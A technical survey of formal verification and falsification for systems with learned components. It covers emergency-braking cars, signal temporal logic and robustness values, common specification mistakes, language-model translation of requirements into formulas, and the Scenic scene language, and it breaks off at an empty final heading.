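# Formal verification, falsification and counterexample-guided methods for AI-based systems

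## What these methods check and what they return

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking systems. Engineers have long used them on computer chips, device drivers and other software, where designers can define correct behaviour exactly. Over the past decade researchers have tried to extend them to systems with learned components, such as neural networks, which get their behaviour from training data instead of from a programmer. Most of this work concerns cars, aircraft and other machines that act in the physical world.

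*Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) writes a verification problem as a triple: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property φ, called the specification, that the system must have. The question is whether S satisfies φ when acting in E, written S‖E ⊨ φ, where ‖ combines the two models into one and ⊨ means "satisfies". A verification program returns yes or no. With a no, it usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which φ fails. With a yes, some programs also supply a proof.

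An emergency-braking car makes the triple concrete. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, simulated a car whose radar measures the distance to an obstacle up to 30 metres away. Beyond that range the car relies on a camera, which feeds a neural network that decides whether there is a vehicle ahead. If the network detects one, the car goes into a warning mode, and as the gap closes the controller moves on to braking and then to full emergency braking. S is the car with its controller and its network. E is a stationary vehicle ahead, a starting distance between 0 and 60 metres, a starting speed between 0 and 40 miles per hour, and the pictures the camera might take. φ is the requirement that the distance never falls to zero. (Engineers usually write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language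 for statements about what holds over time.)

Any answer depends on all three parts. A proof for the stationary vehicle would not cover a vehicle that is moving and brakes hard. Seshia remarks that bugs go undetected when the environment model is wrong, and that the question "when are we done verifying?" often comes down to whether the engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones. For example, a car that never moves off satisfies φ. Pezze and Young, in their textbook on software testing, likewise distinguish conforming to a written specification from meeting the user's real needs.

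### Testing, falsification and verification

In ordinary testing, engineers pick a set of situations, run the system in each and check the results. For a neural network, the usual test measures accuracy on images held out of training. Testing shows how the system behaves in the cases tried and, if they are a fair sample, lets engineers estimate how often it fails in similar cases, but it can't rule out failure. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs.

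Falsification searches for situations in which the system violates φ. An algorithm picks a situation, a simulator runs it, and a program scores how close the run came to violating φ. In many tools, that score guides the next pick. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that people use this approach because the system is often too complex for a proof and testing it in the real world during development can be too dangerous. A genuine counterexample proves that the system can violate φ, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system satisfies φ, however long it ran, because the failure may lie where the algorithm did not look.

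Verification means proving that no counterexample exists within the model. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the two tasks as mirror images. Let M be the model of the whole system, x₀ a starting state, u the input that the environment supplies over time, and y = M(x₀, u) the behaviour that results. Then:

- to verify is to prove that φ(u, y) is true for every x₀ and every u that the model allows;
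- to falsify is to show that φ(u, y) is false for some x₀ and some u.

For a given M and φ, exactly one of these statements is true, but a program may not establish either. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe many verification procedures as a best-effort search for a proof, and falsification as a best-effort search for a counterexample. Either search can end without a result, so the possible outcomes are a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

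A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a proof. Anyone with the simulator can replay the counterexample and watch the car hit the obstacle. A proof usually covers infinitely many runs, which can't all be replayed, so the outsider has to trust the verifier or check the proof itself.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) extends "formal verification" to simulation methods that only search for violations, provided they start from a formal specification. The narrower sense is less likely to mislead readers, because in the broader sense "we verified the system" can mean either a proof or a search that found no bugs.

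### Soundness and completeness

How useful a verifier's answer is depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. Liu and colleagues consider verifiers that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "violated". A sound and complete verifier that always finishes is always right.

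Definitions of soundness and completeness differ slightly in which of the two a false alarm counts against. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines an algorithm as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Under either definition, a sound verifier never passes a system that violates the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

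Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they approximate to save time. Suppose a toy network computes the same quantity, between 0 and 1, at two nodes and outputs the difference, which is always 0. A verifier that records only the range of each node can bound the output only between −1 and 1, so it can't confirm that the output stays below 0.5. The bound encloses every output the network can produce and many that it can't. If everything within the bound satisfies the requirement, so does the network. If part of the bound violates the requirement, the result is inconclusive unless someone finds an actual input that makes the network violate it. Liu and colleagues note that a verifier of this kind may return "violated" for a property that holds.

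Exact methods avoid these false alarms, but the solvers they rely on have drawbacks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can explode as networks grow, and that the solvers may contain shortcuts that break soundness. The network in the proof also differs from the deployed network, because the proof treats weights and sums as exact numbers, while a computer rounds them.

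### Why a component can pass alone and fail in the car

The methods above apply to a network by itself or to the whole car. Engineers call the second case the *closed loop*, in which the system acts on its surroundings and then responds to the resulting changes. For example, when the car brakes, it changes the next picture its camera takes. Testing the network on stored images leaves out this feedback.

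Dreossi and colleagues found pictures in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, failed to detect the car ahead, and ran the braking simulation with the same kind of mistake at different starting speeds and distances. The second-to-last column gives the robustness value, which is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness value | Result |
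|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | no collision |

Three of the mistakes are harmless, but it is hard to guess which, since the car that starts at 35 metres avoids a crash despite starting nearer to the obstacle than any of those that crash. In the 27 mph case, the network's error caused the collision. When the researchers moved the obstacle sideways so that the network recognised it, the value rose to 9.09 and the car no longer crashed. A second network, Inception-v3, misread a picture of a car less than 5 metres away, but this error made no difference. The system ignores the camera at that distance, and the car hits the obstacle from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph.

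The same researchers also built a braking system around a network that recognises cows on the road. The network reached 95% accuracy on images set aside for testing. They then shifted and turned the cow and changed the amount of red in the picture to find images that the network got wrong. In most of the simulations they ran with those images, the car hit the cow. These are old networks in simple simulators, so the figures don't show how cars on sale today would perform. But any accuracy score counts all errors equally, even though some are more dangerous on the road than others.

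Research on self-driving software has since run into the problem on a larger scale. Developers often score a driving model in "open loop" by comparing the path it proposes with the path a human driver took in a recording, so the model's decisions never affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that traditional scores, which measure the distance between the two paths, don't correlate reliably with how well a model drives when it is in control ("closed loop"). Newer scores that account for safety had a rank correlation of 0.90, but across only eight driving systems. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, found weaker correlations, from 0.42 to 0.66 depending on which open-loop ability it compared with closed-loop driving.

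*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives structural reasons for the mismatch. The most important is that a recording contains only the situations that the human driver got into. A model that drifts slightly to the left is soon in a position that no human driver in the data was in, where its next decision may be worse, and small errors compound. Recorded traffic also doesn't react to what the model does, and comparing the model's path with one human's penalises other manoeuvres that would have been just as good. However, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car that keeps re-planning can make up for a perception error. Good component scores are therefore some evidence about the car, but the requirement that matters is on the closed loop.

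### Why learned components are hard to treat

The first obstacle is writing the specification. A verifier for the camera's network would need a formula that is true of exactly those arrays of pixel values that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write such a formula, and having one would largely remove the need for the network. Researchers can state narrower properties, such as that the network's answer stays the same for all images within a small distance of a given photograph. This check assumes the photograph is labeled correctly and doesn't cover images beyond that distance.

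The input space is also very large. The pictures in the braking example are 1000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. Almost all of them are noise, but no simple rule separates the noise from the road scenes.

The environment is open-ended too. Seshia and colleagues write that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to name all the variables a model should contain. The traditional remedy is to let the modeled environment do more than the real one can, so that a proof errs on the safe side. But if a driving model lets other cars do anything, one of them can always ram the car under study, so every design fails and the counterexamples are useless. A stricter model gives more useful counterexamples but may exclude a situation that later causes a fatal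 crash.

Seshia and colleagues suggest getting round the first obstacle by specifying the whole system instead of the network. "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to make precise and doesn't mention pixels. Regulators have done something similar. The US road safety agency's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid contact with a vehicle in front at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. The deadline is September 2029, though Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, say carmakers are unsure whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect. A proof about the whole car still needs some assumption about what the network does. Engineers can assume a limit on the network's error and prove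 the car safe under that limit, but such contracts between components are not yet a complete solution for systems that rely on vision, according to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025).

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first drew these difficulties together in July 2016, in a paper that they later revised as an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Their aim, which they call Verified AI, is AI-based systems with strong and ideally provable assurances of meeting mathematically stated requirements. They list five challenges:

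- Environment modelling: engineers need guarantees that hold even when they are quite unsure what the surroundings contain and how people in them will behave.
- Formal specification: they need a way to state what a system with learned parts should and should not do.
- Modelling systems that learn: they need simplified models of networks with thousands or millions of parameters, some of which go on changing as new data arrive.
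- Computational engines: they need algorithms that can generate realistic training and test data and check quantitative requirements at the scale of real systems.
- Correct-by-construction design: they need ways to build the system so that it meets the specification from the start, instead of checking it afterwards.

### The order of work

In practice, the work goes roughly in this order. Engineers write the requirement, then describe the environment and decide what in it may vary. They search for counterexamples by simulation. When they find one, they check that it is real and work out which part of the system, or of the model, is at fault. They then repair the system by retraining the network on the failures or changing the controller's parameters, or they use an algorithm to synthesise a new design that avoids the failures found so far. If a proof is feasible, it comes next. Once the system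 is in operation, a monitor checks whether the assumptions still hold. *Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, follows a similar path from formulating the problem through falsification to formal analysis and monitoring.

Engineers search for counterexamples before attempting a proof because the search usually takes less work and a single counterexample rules out a proof. Some procedures now combine search and proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the possible starting states of a camera-guided system into small cells. For each cell, it simulates many samples to look for a failure and also computes sound bounds on where the system can go next. The order is not strict, because every repair changes S and engineers must then search again.

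## Writing the requirement as a formula

Engineers first turn a requirement in ordinary language into a formula that a program can check against a run of the system. For cars, aircraft and other physical systems, they mostly use signal temporal logic (STL). A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as a car's speed or the pressure in a boiler. An STL formula sets a condition on one or more signals, and each run either satisfies it or doesn't.

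STL extends two older logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of steps at which certain statements are true or false. It can express the order of events but not how many seconds separate them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, and STL also compares measured quantities with numbers. The difference between MTL and STL is small. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) convert an STL formula to MTL by replacing each comparison, such as "speed above 100", with a label that is true whenever the comparison holds.

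### The parts of a formula

The smallest formula is an atom, which compares a quantity with a number at one moment, as in speed ≤ 120. *Not*, *and* and *or* combine formulas in the usual way, and "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B". Three more operators deal with time. Each has a window, written here in small numbers that count seconds from the present moment:

- always₀₋₂₀ (speed ≤ 120) is true if the speed is at most 120 at every moment of the next 20 seconds.
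- eventually₀₋₂₀ (speed ≤ 120) is true if the speed is at most 120 at one or more of those moments.
- (warning on) until₀₋₃ (brakes on) is true if the brakes come on at some moment in the next 3 seconds and the warning stays on up to that moment.

Papers often print *always* as □ or G and *eventually* as ◇ or F. *Until* is the only one of the three operators that is necessary, because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ".

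When one operator is nested inside another, the inner window restarts at each moment the outer one covers. The requirements below come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between tools for analysing physical systems with digital controllers. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the formulas that the competing tools had to falsify.

| System | Formula | In words |
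|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft with automatic ground avoidance | always₀₋₁₅ (altitude > 0) | The aircraft doesn't hit the ground in the first 15 seconds. |
| Pacemaker | always₀₋₁₀ (paces ≤ 15) and eventually₀₋₁₀ (paces ≥ 8) | Within 10 seconds the count of paces reaches 8, and it never passes 15. |
| Five cars in a line | always₀₋₇₀ eventually₀₋₃₀ (gap ≥ 15) | From any moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars reaches 15 within the following 30 seconds. |

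### The robustness value

A true-or-false answer is too coarse to guide a search. If a car's speed must not exceed 120, a run that peaks at 60 and a run that peaks at 119 both satisfy the formula, although the second came far closer to violating it. The robustness value, already used in the results for the braking car, measures how close a run came to violating the formula. It is a single number for the whole run, and a program computes it from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. The notation ρ(φ, t) stands for the robustness value of φ at time t. To compute it, the program needs each atom in the form of a comparison with zero, so speed ≤ 120 becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0.

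| Formula | Value at time t |
|---|---|
| atom h ≥ 0 | h(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ, from a to b | the infimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | the supremum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until ψ, from a to b | the supremum, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of the minimum of ρ(ψ, t′) and the infimum of ρ(φ, t″) over all t″ from t to t′ |

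The infimum and supremum extend the minimum and maximum to continuous time, where a signal may approach a lowest or highest value without reaching it. A simulation produces a finite list of samples, so the infimum and supremum are the lowest and highest values in that list. The rules for *always* and *eventually* follow from those for *and* and *or*, since *always* amounts to a chain of *ands*, one for each moment, and *eventually* to a chain of *ors*.

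The sign of the value shows whether a run satisfies the requirement, as it did for the braking car, but a value of zero can mean either. A run that peaks at exactly 120 has a value of zero for both speed ≤ 120, which it satisfies, and speed < 120, which it violates.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through an example from the competition, a simulated car with an automatic transmission that starts at rest. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325, and the simulator returns the speed, the engine speed and the gear. The requirement, known as AT1, is always₀₋₂₀ (speed ≤ 120). By the rules above, its value is the lowest value of 120 − speed over the first 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the peak speed in that time.

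In one run, the throttle is fully open until about the 17th second and then eases off. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the value is about +0.4 and the run satisfies the requirement. In another run, the throttle stays fully open. The speed reaches 120.2 at the 20th second, so the value is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample.

Falsification is now a minimisation problem. In the earlier notation, the search looks for the starting state x₀ and input u that make ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) at time 0 as low as possible, and stops as soon as it drops below zero. For AT1, where the starting state is fixed, the researchers describe the input by seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread evenly over 50 seconds, so the search has ten numbers to choose. General-purpose optimisation algorithms can do this without any information about the car's inner workings.

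The value depends only on the worst moment, so a run that touches 119.6 for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for ten seconds. It also measures distance in the quantity, not in time, which is why *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) calls it a "vertical margin". Under the requirement eventually₀₋₁₀ (speed ≤ 30), a car that slows to 25 after one second gets the same value as one that slows to 25 just before the deadline, although the second nearly failed. The 2015 paper adds averaged versions of the time operators to the logic so that the score can also reflect timing.

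### How a formula goes wrong

In the near miss above, the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, but the run counts as a pass because the formula covers only that window. The window is too short if the danger is a car going faster than 120 on a given stretch of road, but it may be fine if the requirement is about how hard the car may accelerate from rest. A program can't determine which the engineer meant. The threshold has the same weakness, since the two runs peak only 0.6 apart and nothing suggests that one is safe and the other dangerous. Engineers can guard against these problems by examining runs with small positive values as well as counterexamples, and by repeating the search with a longer window or a stricter limit.

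A formula can also be true for the wrong reason. Any system in which no request ever occurs satisfies "always, if a request occurs, then eventually an acknowledgement occurs", as Dokhanchi and colleagues point out. Researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. The request may be missing because of a mistake in the model, in which case checking the formula reveals neither that mistake nor any fault in the acknowledgement. According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, most specifications in industry have the form "always, if this trigger, then that response", so the danger is widespread.

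One of the competition's requirements for the automatic-transmission car shows how easily a run can pass without testing the intended property. It requires the speed to stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Any run in which the engine reaches 3,000 during those 30 seconds satisfies the formula, however fast the car goes. A tester who pressed the throttle hard in a hundred runs might see them all pass without ever testing the speed limit.

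At the extreme, the formula is true of every possible run. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them wrote:

eventually₀₋₃₀ (if speed > 100 then always₀₋₂₀ (speed > 100))

Every run satisfies this formula, even one in which the car stays parked. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition after "if" is false at that moment, which makes the implication true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the part after "then" is true at the start, because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. A falsification tool could therefore search forever without finding a failure. The writer should have used *and* instead of "if … then".

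A program can catch some of these mistakes before anyone runs a simulation. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that checks the formula alone for three problems. It looks for formulas that are always true or never true, parts joined by *and* that add nothing to the rest, and parts that have no effect on whether the formula holds. The tool has to account for how the atoms relate. A speed above 100 is also above 80, so a program that treated "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as unrelated would miss errors that depend on the connection. A further check uses the system's runs to pick out those that satisfy the requirement vacuously. None of these checks can show that 120 is the wrong limit.

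### Signals on different scales

Some formulas state the requirement correctly and still mislead the search. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute:

always₀₋₃₀ (if engine speed > 4,000 then speed > 20)

At each moment, the value is the larger of 4,000 − engine speed and car speed − 20. Suppose the engine is at 3,000 and the car at 25. The two numbers are then 1,000 and 5, so the value is 1,000. If the next run slows the car to 15 with the engine still at 3,000, one of the two conditions for a violation is met, but the value is still 1,000. It doesn't reflect the progress made by slowing the car. This is the scale problem, in which a signal measured in thousands hides one measured in tens. The problem also depends on the choice of units. In revolutions per hour, the limit becomes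 240,000 and the gap of 1,000 becomes 60,000, although the requirement hasn't changed.

With *and*, the signal with the smaller values hides the other one. Suppose a car with five gears must keep its gear below 6 and its speed below 130. The gear condition can never fail, but its margin is only between 1 and 5. Because *and* takes the minimum of the two margins, the gear margin sets the formula's value until the speed is within a few units of 130.

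Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two parts. Their algorithm picks one part of the formula, tries for a while to falsify it, and then either continues or switches, much as a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. It scores each part by how far its value has fallen relative to the values seen before, so the units don't matter. The method handles only a single *and* or *or* inside an *always*.

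ForeSee, one of the eight tools that Khandait and colleagues list for the 2026 competition, extends the idea to formulas with more parts. Wherever *and* or *or* joins several parts, ForeSee computes a number for one of them and only true or false for the others. Suppose it chooses the car's speed in the example above. Whenever the engine is at or below 4,000, the requirement can't fail, so ForeSee sets the value at that moment to plus infinity, which in effect excludes it. At the remaining moments the value is speed − 20, and the lowest of these values guides the search. The engine's numbers, which are in the thousands, don't enter the calculation. With *and*, a false part sets the value to minus infinity, since the requirement has already failed. The sign of the result still shows whether the run satisfies the formula.

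If the engine never passes 4,000 in any run, choosing the part about the car's speed gives infinity everywhere, so the search has no guidance. ForeSee therefore learns which part to choose by running short searches with different parts and returning more often to those that lowered the value. Its developers compared it with Breach, an established tool that uses the ordinary robustness value, on 30 requirements with 30 attempts at each. ForeSee found counterexamples more often for 25 requirements and less often for four.

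Rescaling the signals by hand is unreliable, though it looks simpler. The developers also tested the requirement that speed stays below 135 and engine speed below 4,780, multiplying the speed by different factors. Breach did worst with a factor of 100, which put both signals in the thousands, and best with a factor below 1. This is probably because the value of an *and* formula is the smaller of its two margins, so shrinking the speed let it guide the search. To choose such a factor, an engineer would have had to know in advance that speed was the better guide.

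### Requirements on the whole system

These formulas all concern speeds, distances and counts, not camera images. For a system that relies on perception, this is deliberate. The camera's network has no usable specification of its own, so the requirement has to be on the whole system. For the emergency-braking car, the requirement is the formula `always (distance > 0)`.

The competition treats its two neural-network controllers in the same way. One holds a magnet in the air at a height the user sets. Whenever the magnet is off by more than a small tolerance, it must come back within 2 seconds and then stay within the tolerance for 1 second. The other regulates a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th second to the 35th. An engineer could replace either network with a conventional controller and keep the formula. Neither network handles images, so these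 cases show the form of the requirement but don't test it on perception.

A system-level formula has to refer to the right signal. The simulator provides the true distance to the obstacle, but the car has only an estimate. If the network misses the obstacle, the estimated distance may stay large right up to the crash, and the crash could then satisfy a formula about the estimate. On a real road, nobody has the true distance at every moment, so the same requirement is harder to check there than in simulation. The formula also does not show whether a violation came from the camera's network, the controller or the brakes. Engineers accept these limitations because they would otherwise have no precise requirement. For example, they can require an aircraft that taxis by camera to stay near the centre line without defining what a centre line looks like.

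### Where requirements come from

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, and someone then has to formalise them. Templates help because a few forms cover many cases: something always holds, something happens at least once, a quantity settles and stays settled, or a trigger leads to a response. ViSpec, a graphical tool from the group that developed the checks described above, lets engineers combine such forms and then produces the formula. People made mistakes with ViSpec too, which prompted the researchers to test experts who write formulas directly.

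A second source is recorded runs. In requirement mining, an engineer writes a formula with a blank in it, such as always₀₋₂₀ (speed ≤ p), and a program finds values of p for which the recordings satisfy the formula. The two runs of the automatic-transmission car peak at 119.6 and 120.2, so the tightest limit that both satisfy is 120.2. The approach dates back at least to *Parametric identification of temporal properties* (Asarin, Donzé, Maler and Nickovic, 2011), which *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (2024) cites. A mined formula describes what the system did, which may differ from what it should do. Here the mined limit allows a run that violates the original limit. Mining is therefore better suited to finding out how an existing system behaves, or to suggesting numbers for an engineer to review, than to setting safety limits.

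A third way is to have a language model translate the requirement into a formula. Early translation programs accepted only restricted English or a fixed set of sentence patterns. Large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they do better than earlier neural translators on shared tests.

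In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, paired with STL formulas and drawn from six fields of engineering. They generated the formulas first, from templates, and had a language model write a matching sentence for each. In 73% of the pairs, the translator has to calculate something, such as converting "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or "10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to do the translation, and it calls a calculator for such conversions.

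Under the strict score below, a translation is correct only if its structure and numbers match the reference formula. People then judged 100 English samples by meaning, accepting formulas that were written differently but equivalent. The last column gives the score on about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, in both languages.

| Translator | Strict match, English | Human judgement, English | Hand-written requirements |
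|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | not reported | not reported |

The small model's large lead under strict matching almost disappears when people judge the meaning, so most of that lead came from having learned the expected format. All the translators that people rated got about half of the requirements wrong. Scores are higher on DeepSTL, an older collection of grammar-generated sentences that use abstract symbols and need no unit conversions. A version of the small model without the calculator reached 81% there, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 66%. The commercial models date from the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

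Studies of LTL, which has no measured quantities or time limits, show a different weakness, which is that a translator can get the logic right but connect it to the wrong things. Given "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", it may correctly produce "eventually A, and after that eventually B". The formula is useless until A and B refer to actions and objects defined in the robot's software, in this case a search for `backpack` and a delivery to `loading_dock`. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures this step in traffic-light, search-and-rescue and warehouse settings. Existing systems handled the logic reliably but struggled to connect it to the right actions and objects.

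In *GinSign*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) report that Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, got the logical structure right in 100% of cases in all three settings. When the named actions and objects also had to be right, its score fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for the warehouse, where the wording of a request often differs from the name in the software. GinSign, which first chooses the action and then considers only objects of a type that the action accepts, scored between 93% and 98%. It has been tested only on this benchmark, which has at most 175 named objects in a setting.

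### Checking a translated formula

A parser can check whether a translated formula is well formed. A second check, that some run satisfies the formula and another violates it, rules out contradictions and formulas that are always true, like the expert's. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) built both checks into an LTL translator and used the results as a reward in training. They trained and tested it on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields. Although 86% of its formulas passed the second check, only 28% had the same meaning as the reference, so at least two-thirds of those that passed were wrong.

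A solver can test whether two formulas mean the same thing by looking for a run that satisfies one but not the other. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent, however different they look. This test is stricter than comparing the formulas' text and fairer than comparing their structure. A new requirement has no reference formula to compare with, but an engineer can still apply the test to two translations from different models. Any run that satisfies only one translation gives the engineer a concrete case for deciding what the requirement should allow.

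Quansah and Bonnah's system also translates formulas back into English so that engineers who don't read temporal logic can review them. This helps, but reviewers can still miss errors. In English, the expert's faulty formula becomes something like "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, it stays above 100 for 20 seconds", which is easy to mistake for the original requirement. The automatic check for formulas that are always true catches this error.

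Detecting wrong numbers requires a different test. If a translator leaves "10,000 ft" as 10,000 in a system that measures height in metres, the formula is well formed, some runs satisfy it and others don't, and the English version looks right. Evaluating the formula on runs whose correct verdict is known can expose the mistake. For example, a flight that climbs to 4,000 metres has passed 10,000 feet and should satisfy the requirement, but the faulty formula rejects it. English and Walker's benchmark includes sample runs for this purpose.

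## Describing the environment and what may vary

A formula defines which runs pass, but the tester also has to choose which situations to run. The tester lists the quantities that may vary, gives each a range and rules out combinations that can't occur. These choices limit what any search can find. The US braking standard covers speeds up to 62 mph, but the braking car's environment model allowed starting speeds only up to 40 mph. A search within that model could never find a crash that happens only at 50 mph.

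### Changing pixels or changing the scene

One way to vary the input to a camera-based system is to alter the picture directly. An adversarial example is a picture x plus a change δ, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. The search for δ works on raw colour values, and each picture in the braking example has 1.8 million of them.

The alternative is to vary the scene and render an image from it. The tester chooses a semantic feature space Θ, in which each point θ is a list of meaningful quantities, such as the time of day and the position and colour of a car. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) defines a semantic counterexample as a point that lies within a small distance ε of the original θ and makes the network's output wrong. A differentiable renderer lets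 a program calculate how a small change in each feature affects the image. The paper uses this to adapt standard pixel attacks to search over features.

A pixel counterexample proves that the network's answer is unstable near one picture. That matters if an attacker can tamper with the camera's images, but an engineer learns little from it about how the network will behave on the road, because δ is usually a pattern that no weather or traffic would produce. An engineer can describe a semantic counterexample in words, such as "it fails when the parked car is orange", and then rebuild the scene, test the whole car in it or photograph real examples. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) argued for searching for semantic counterexamples and judging the results by a requirement on the whole system, though it described its own experiments as preliminary. Such a search can find only failures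 that depend on the listed features and appear in pictures the renderer can draw, so a network that passes may still be easy to fool with pixel changes.

### Scenic, a language for scenes

Choosing every feature of a scene independently at random produces mostly nonsense. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that if a program placed a dozen cars on a map this way, some would face sideways or backwards and others would overlap. Their solution is Scenic, a probabilistic programming language in which one program describes a family of scenes and each execution draws one at random. They needed only about 20 lines to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

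The program below describes a version of the braking example, with a stalled car somewhere ahead of the car under test.

```
1  param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
2  param carla_map = 'Town04'
3  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
4  param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
5  ego = new Car
6  gap = VerifaiRange(10, 60)
7  stalled = new Car ahead of ego by gap,
8      facing Range(-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection
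9  require (distance from ego to intersection) > 80
```

- Lines 1 to 3 load a road map and a library for CARLA, a driving simulator. The library defines cars, roads and the direction of traffic at each point.
- Line 4 makes the weather clear or very wet, with equal probability.
- Line 5 creates the car under test, which Scenic calls the ego. The line gives no position, so Scenic uses the default for cars, a random point on a road, facing along it.
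- Line 6 allows a gap of 10 to 60 metres but gives it no probability distribution. It leaves the choice to an outside search program, which can use the results of earlier simulations.
- Lines 7 and 8 put the stalled car that far ahead, turned up to 15 degrees from the direction of the road. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north.
- Line 9 is a hard constraint, which keeps the car under test more than 80 metres from any junction at the start. The stalled car may be closer to one.

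Scenic enforces constraints by rejection sampling. It draws a value for each random quantity, builds the scene, checks the constraints and starts again if any fails. It also checks some conditions by default, such as that no two objects overlap. Fremont and colleagues added algorithms that exclude regions that can't satisfy the constraints before sampling, since Scenic could otherwise reject almost every sample when the constraints are strict.

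Rejection changes the mix of scenes. On a bend, a point 60 metres straight ahead is often off the road, so Scenic discards more scenes with long gaps than with short ones. A tester who wants to know how often the car fails, not just whether it can, has to account for this.

Constraints can also be soft. For example, `require[0.5]` requires a condition to hold with probability at least one half, which is useful for ensuring that a training set contains enough of some type of scene.

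An object can also have a behaviour, a small function that runs alongside the simulator and chooses the object's actions at each time step. For example, a parked car can wait until the ego is within 15 metres and then pull out. A constraint can also cover the whole run, as in `require always`. Such a constraint determines which runs are kept, and is easy to confuse with the specification, which defines what the system must do in those runs. If an engineer wrote `require always (distance from ego to stalled) > 5`, Scenic would discard every run in which the cars came within 5 metres of each other, including all the crashes.

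### What newer versions changed

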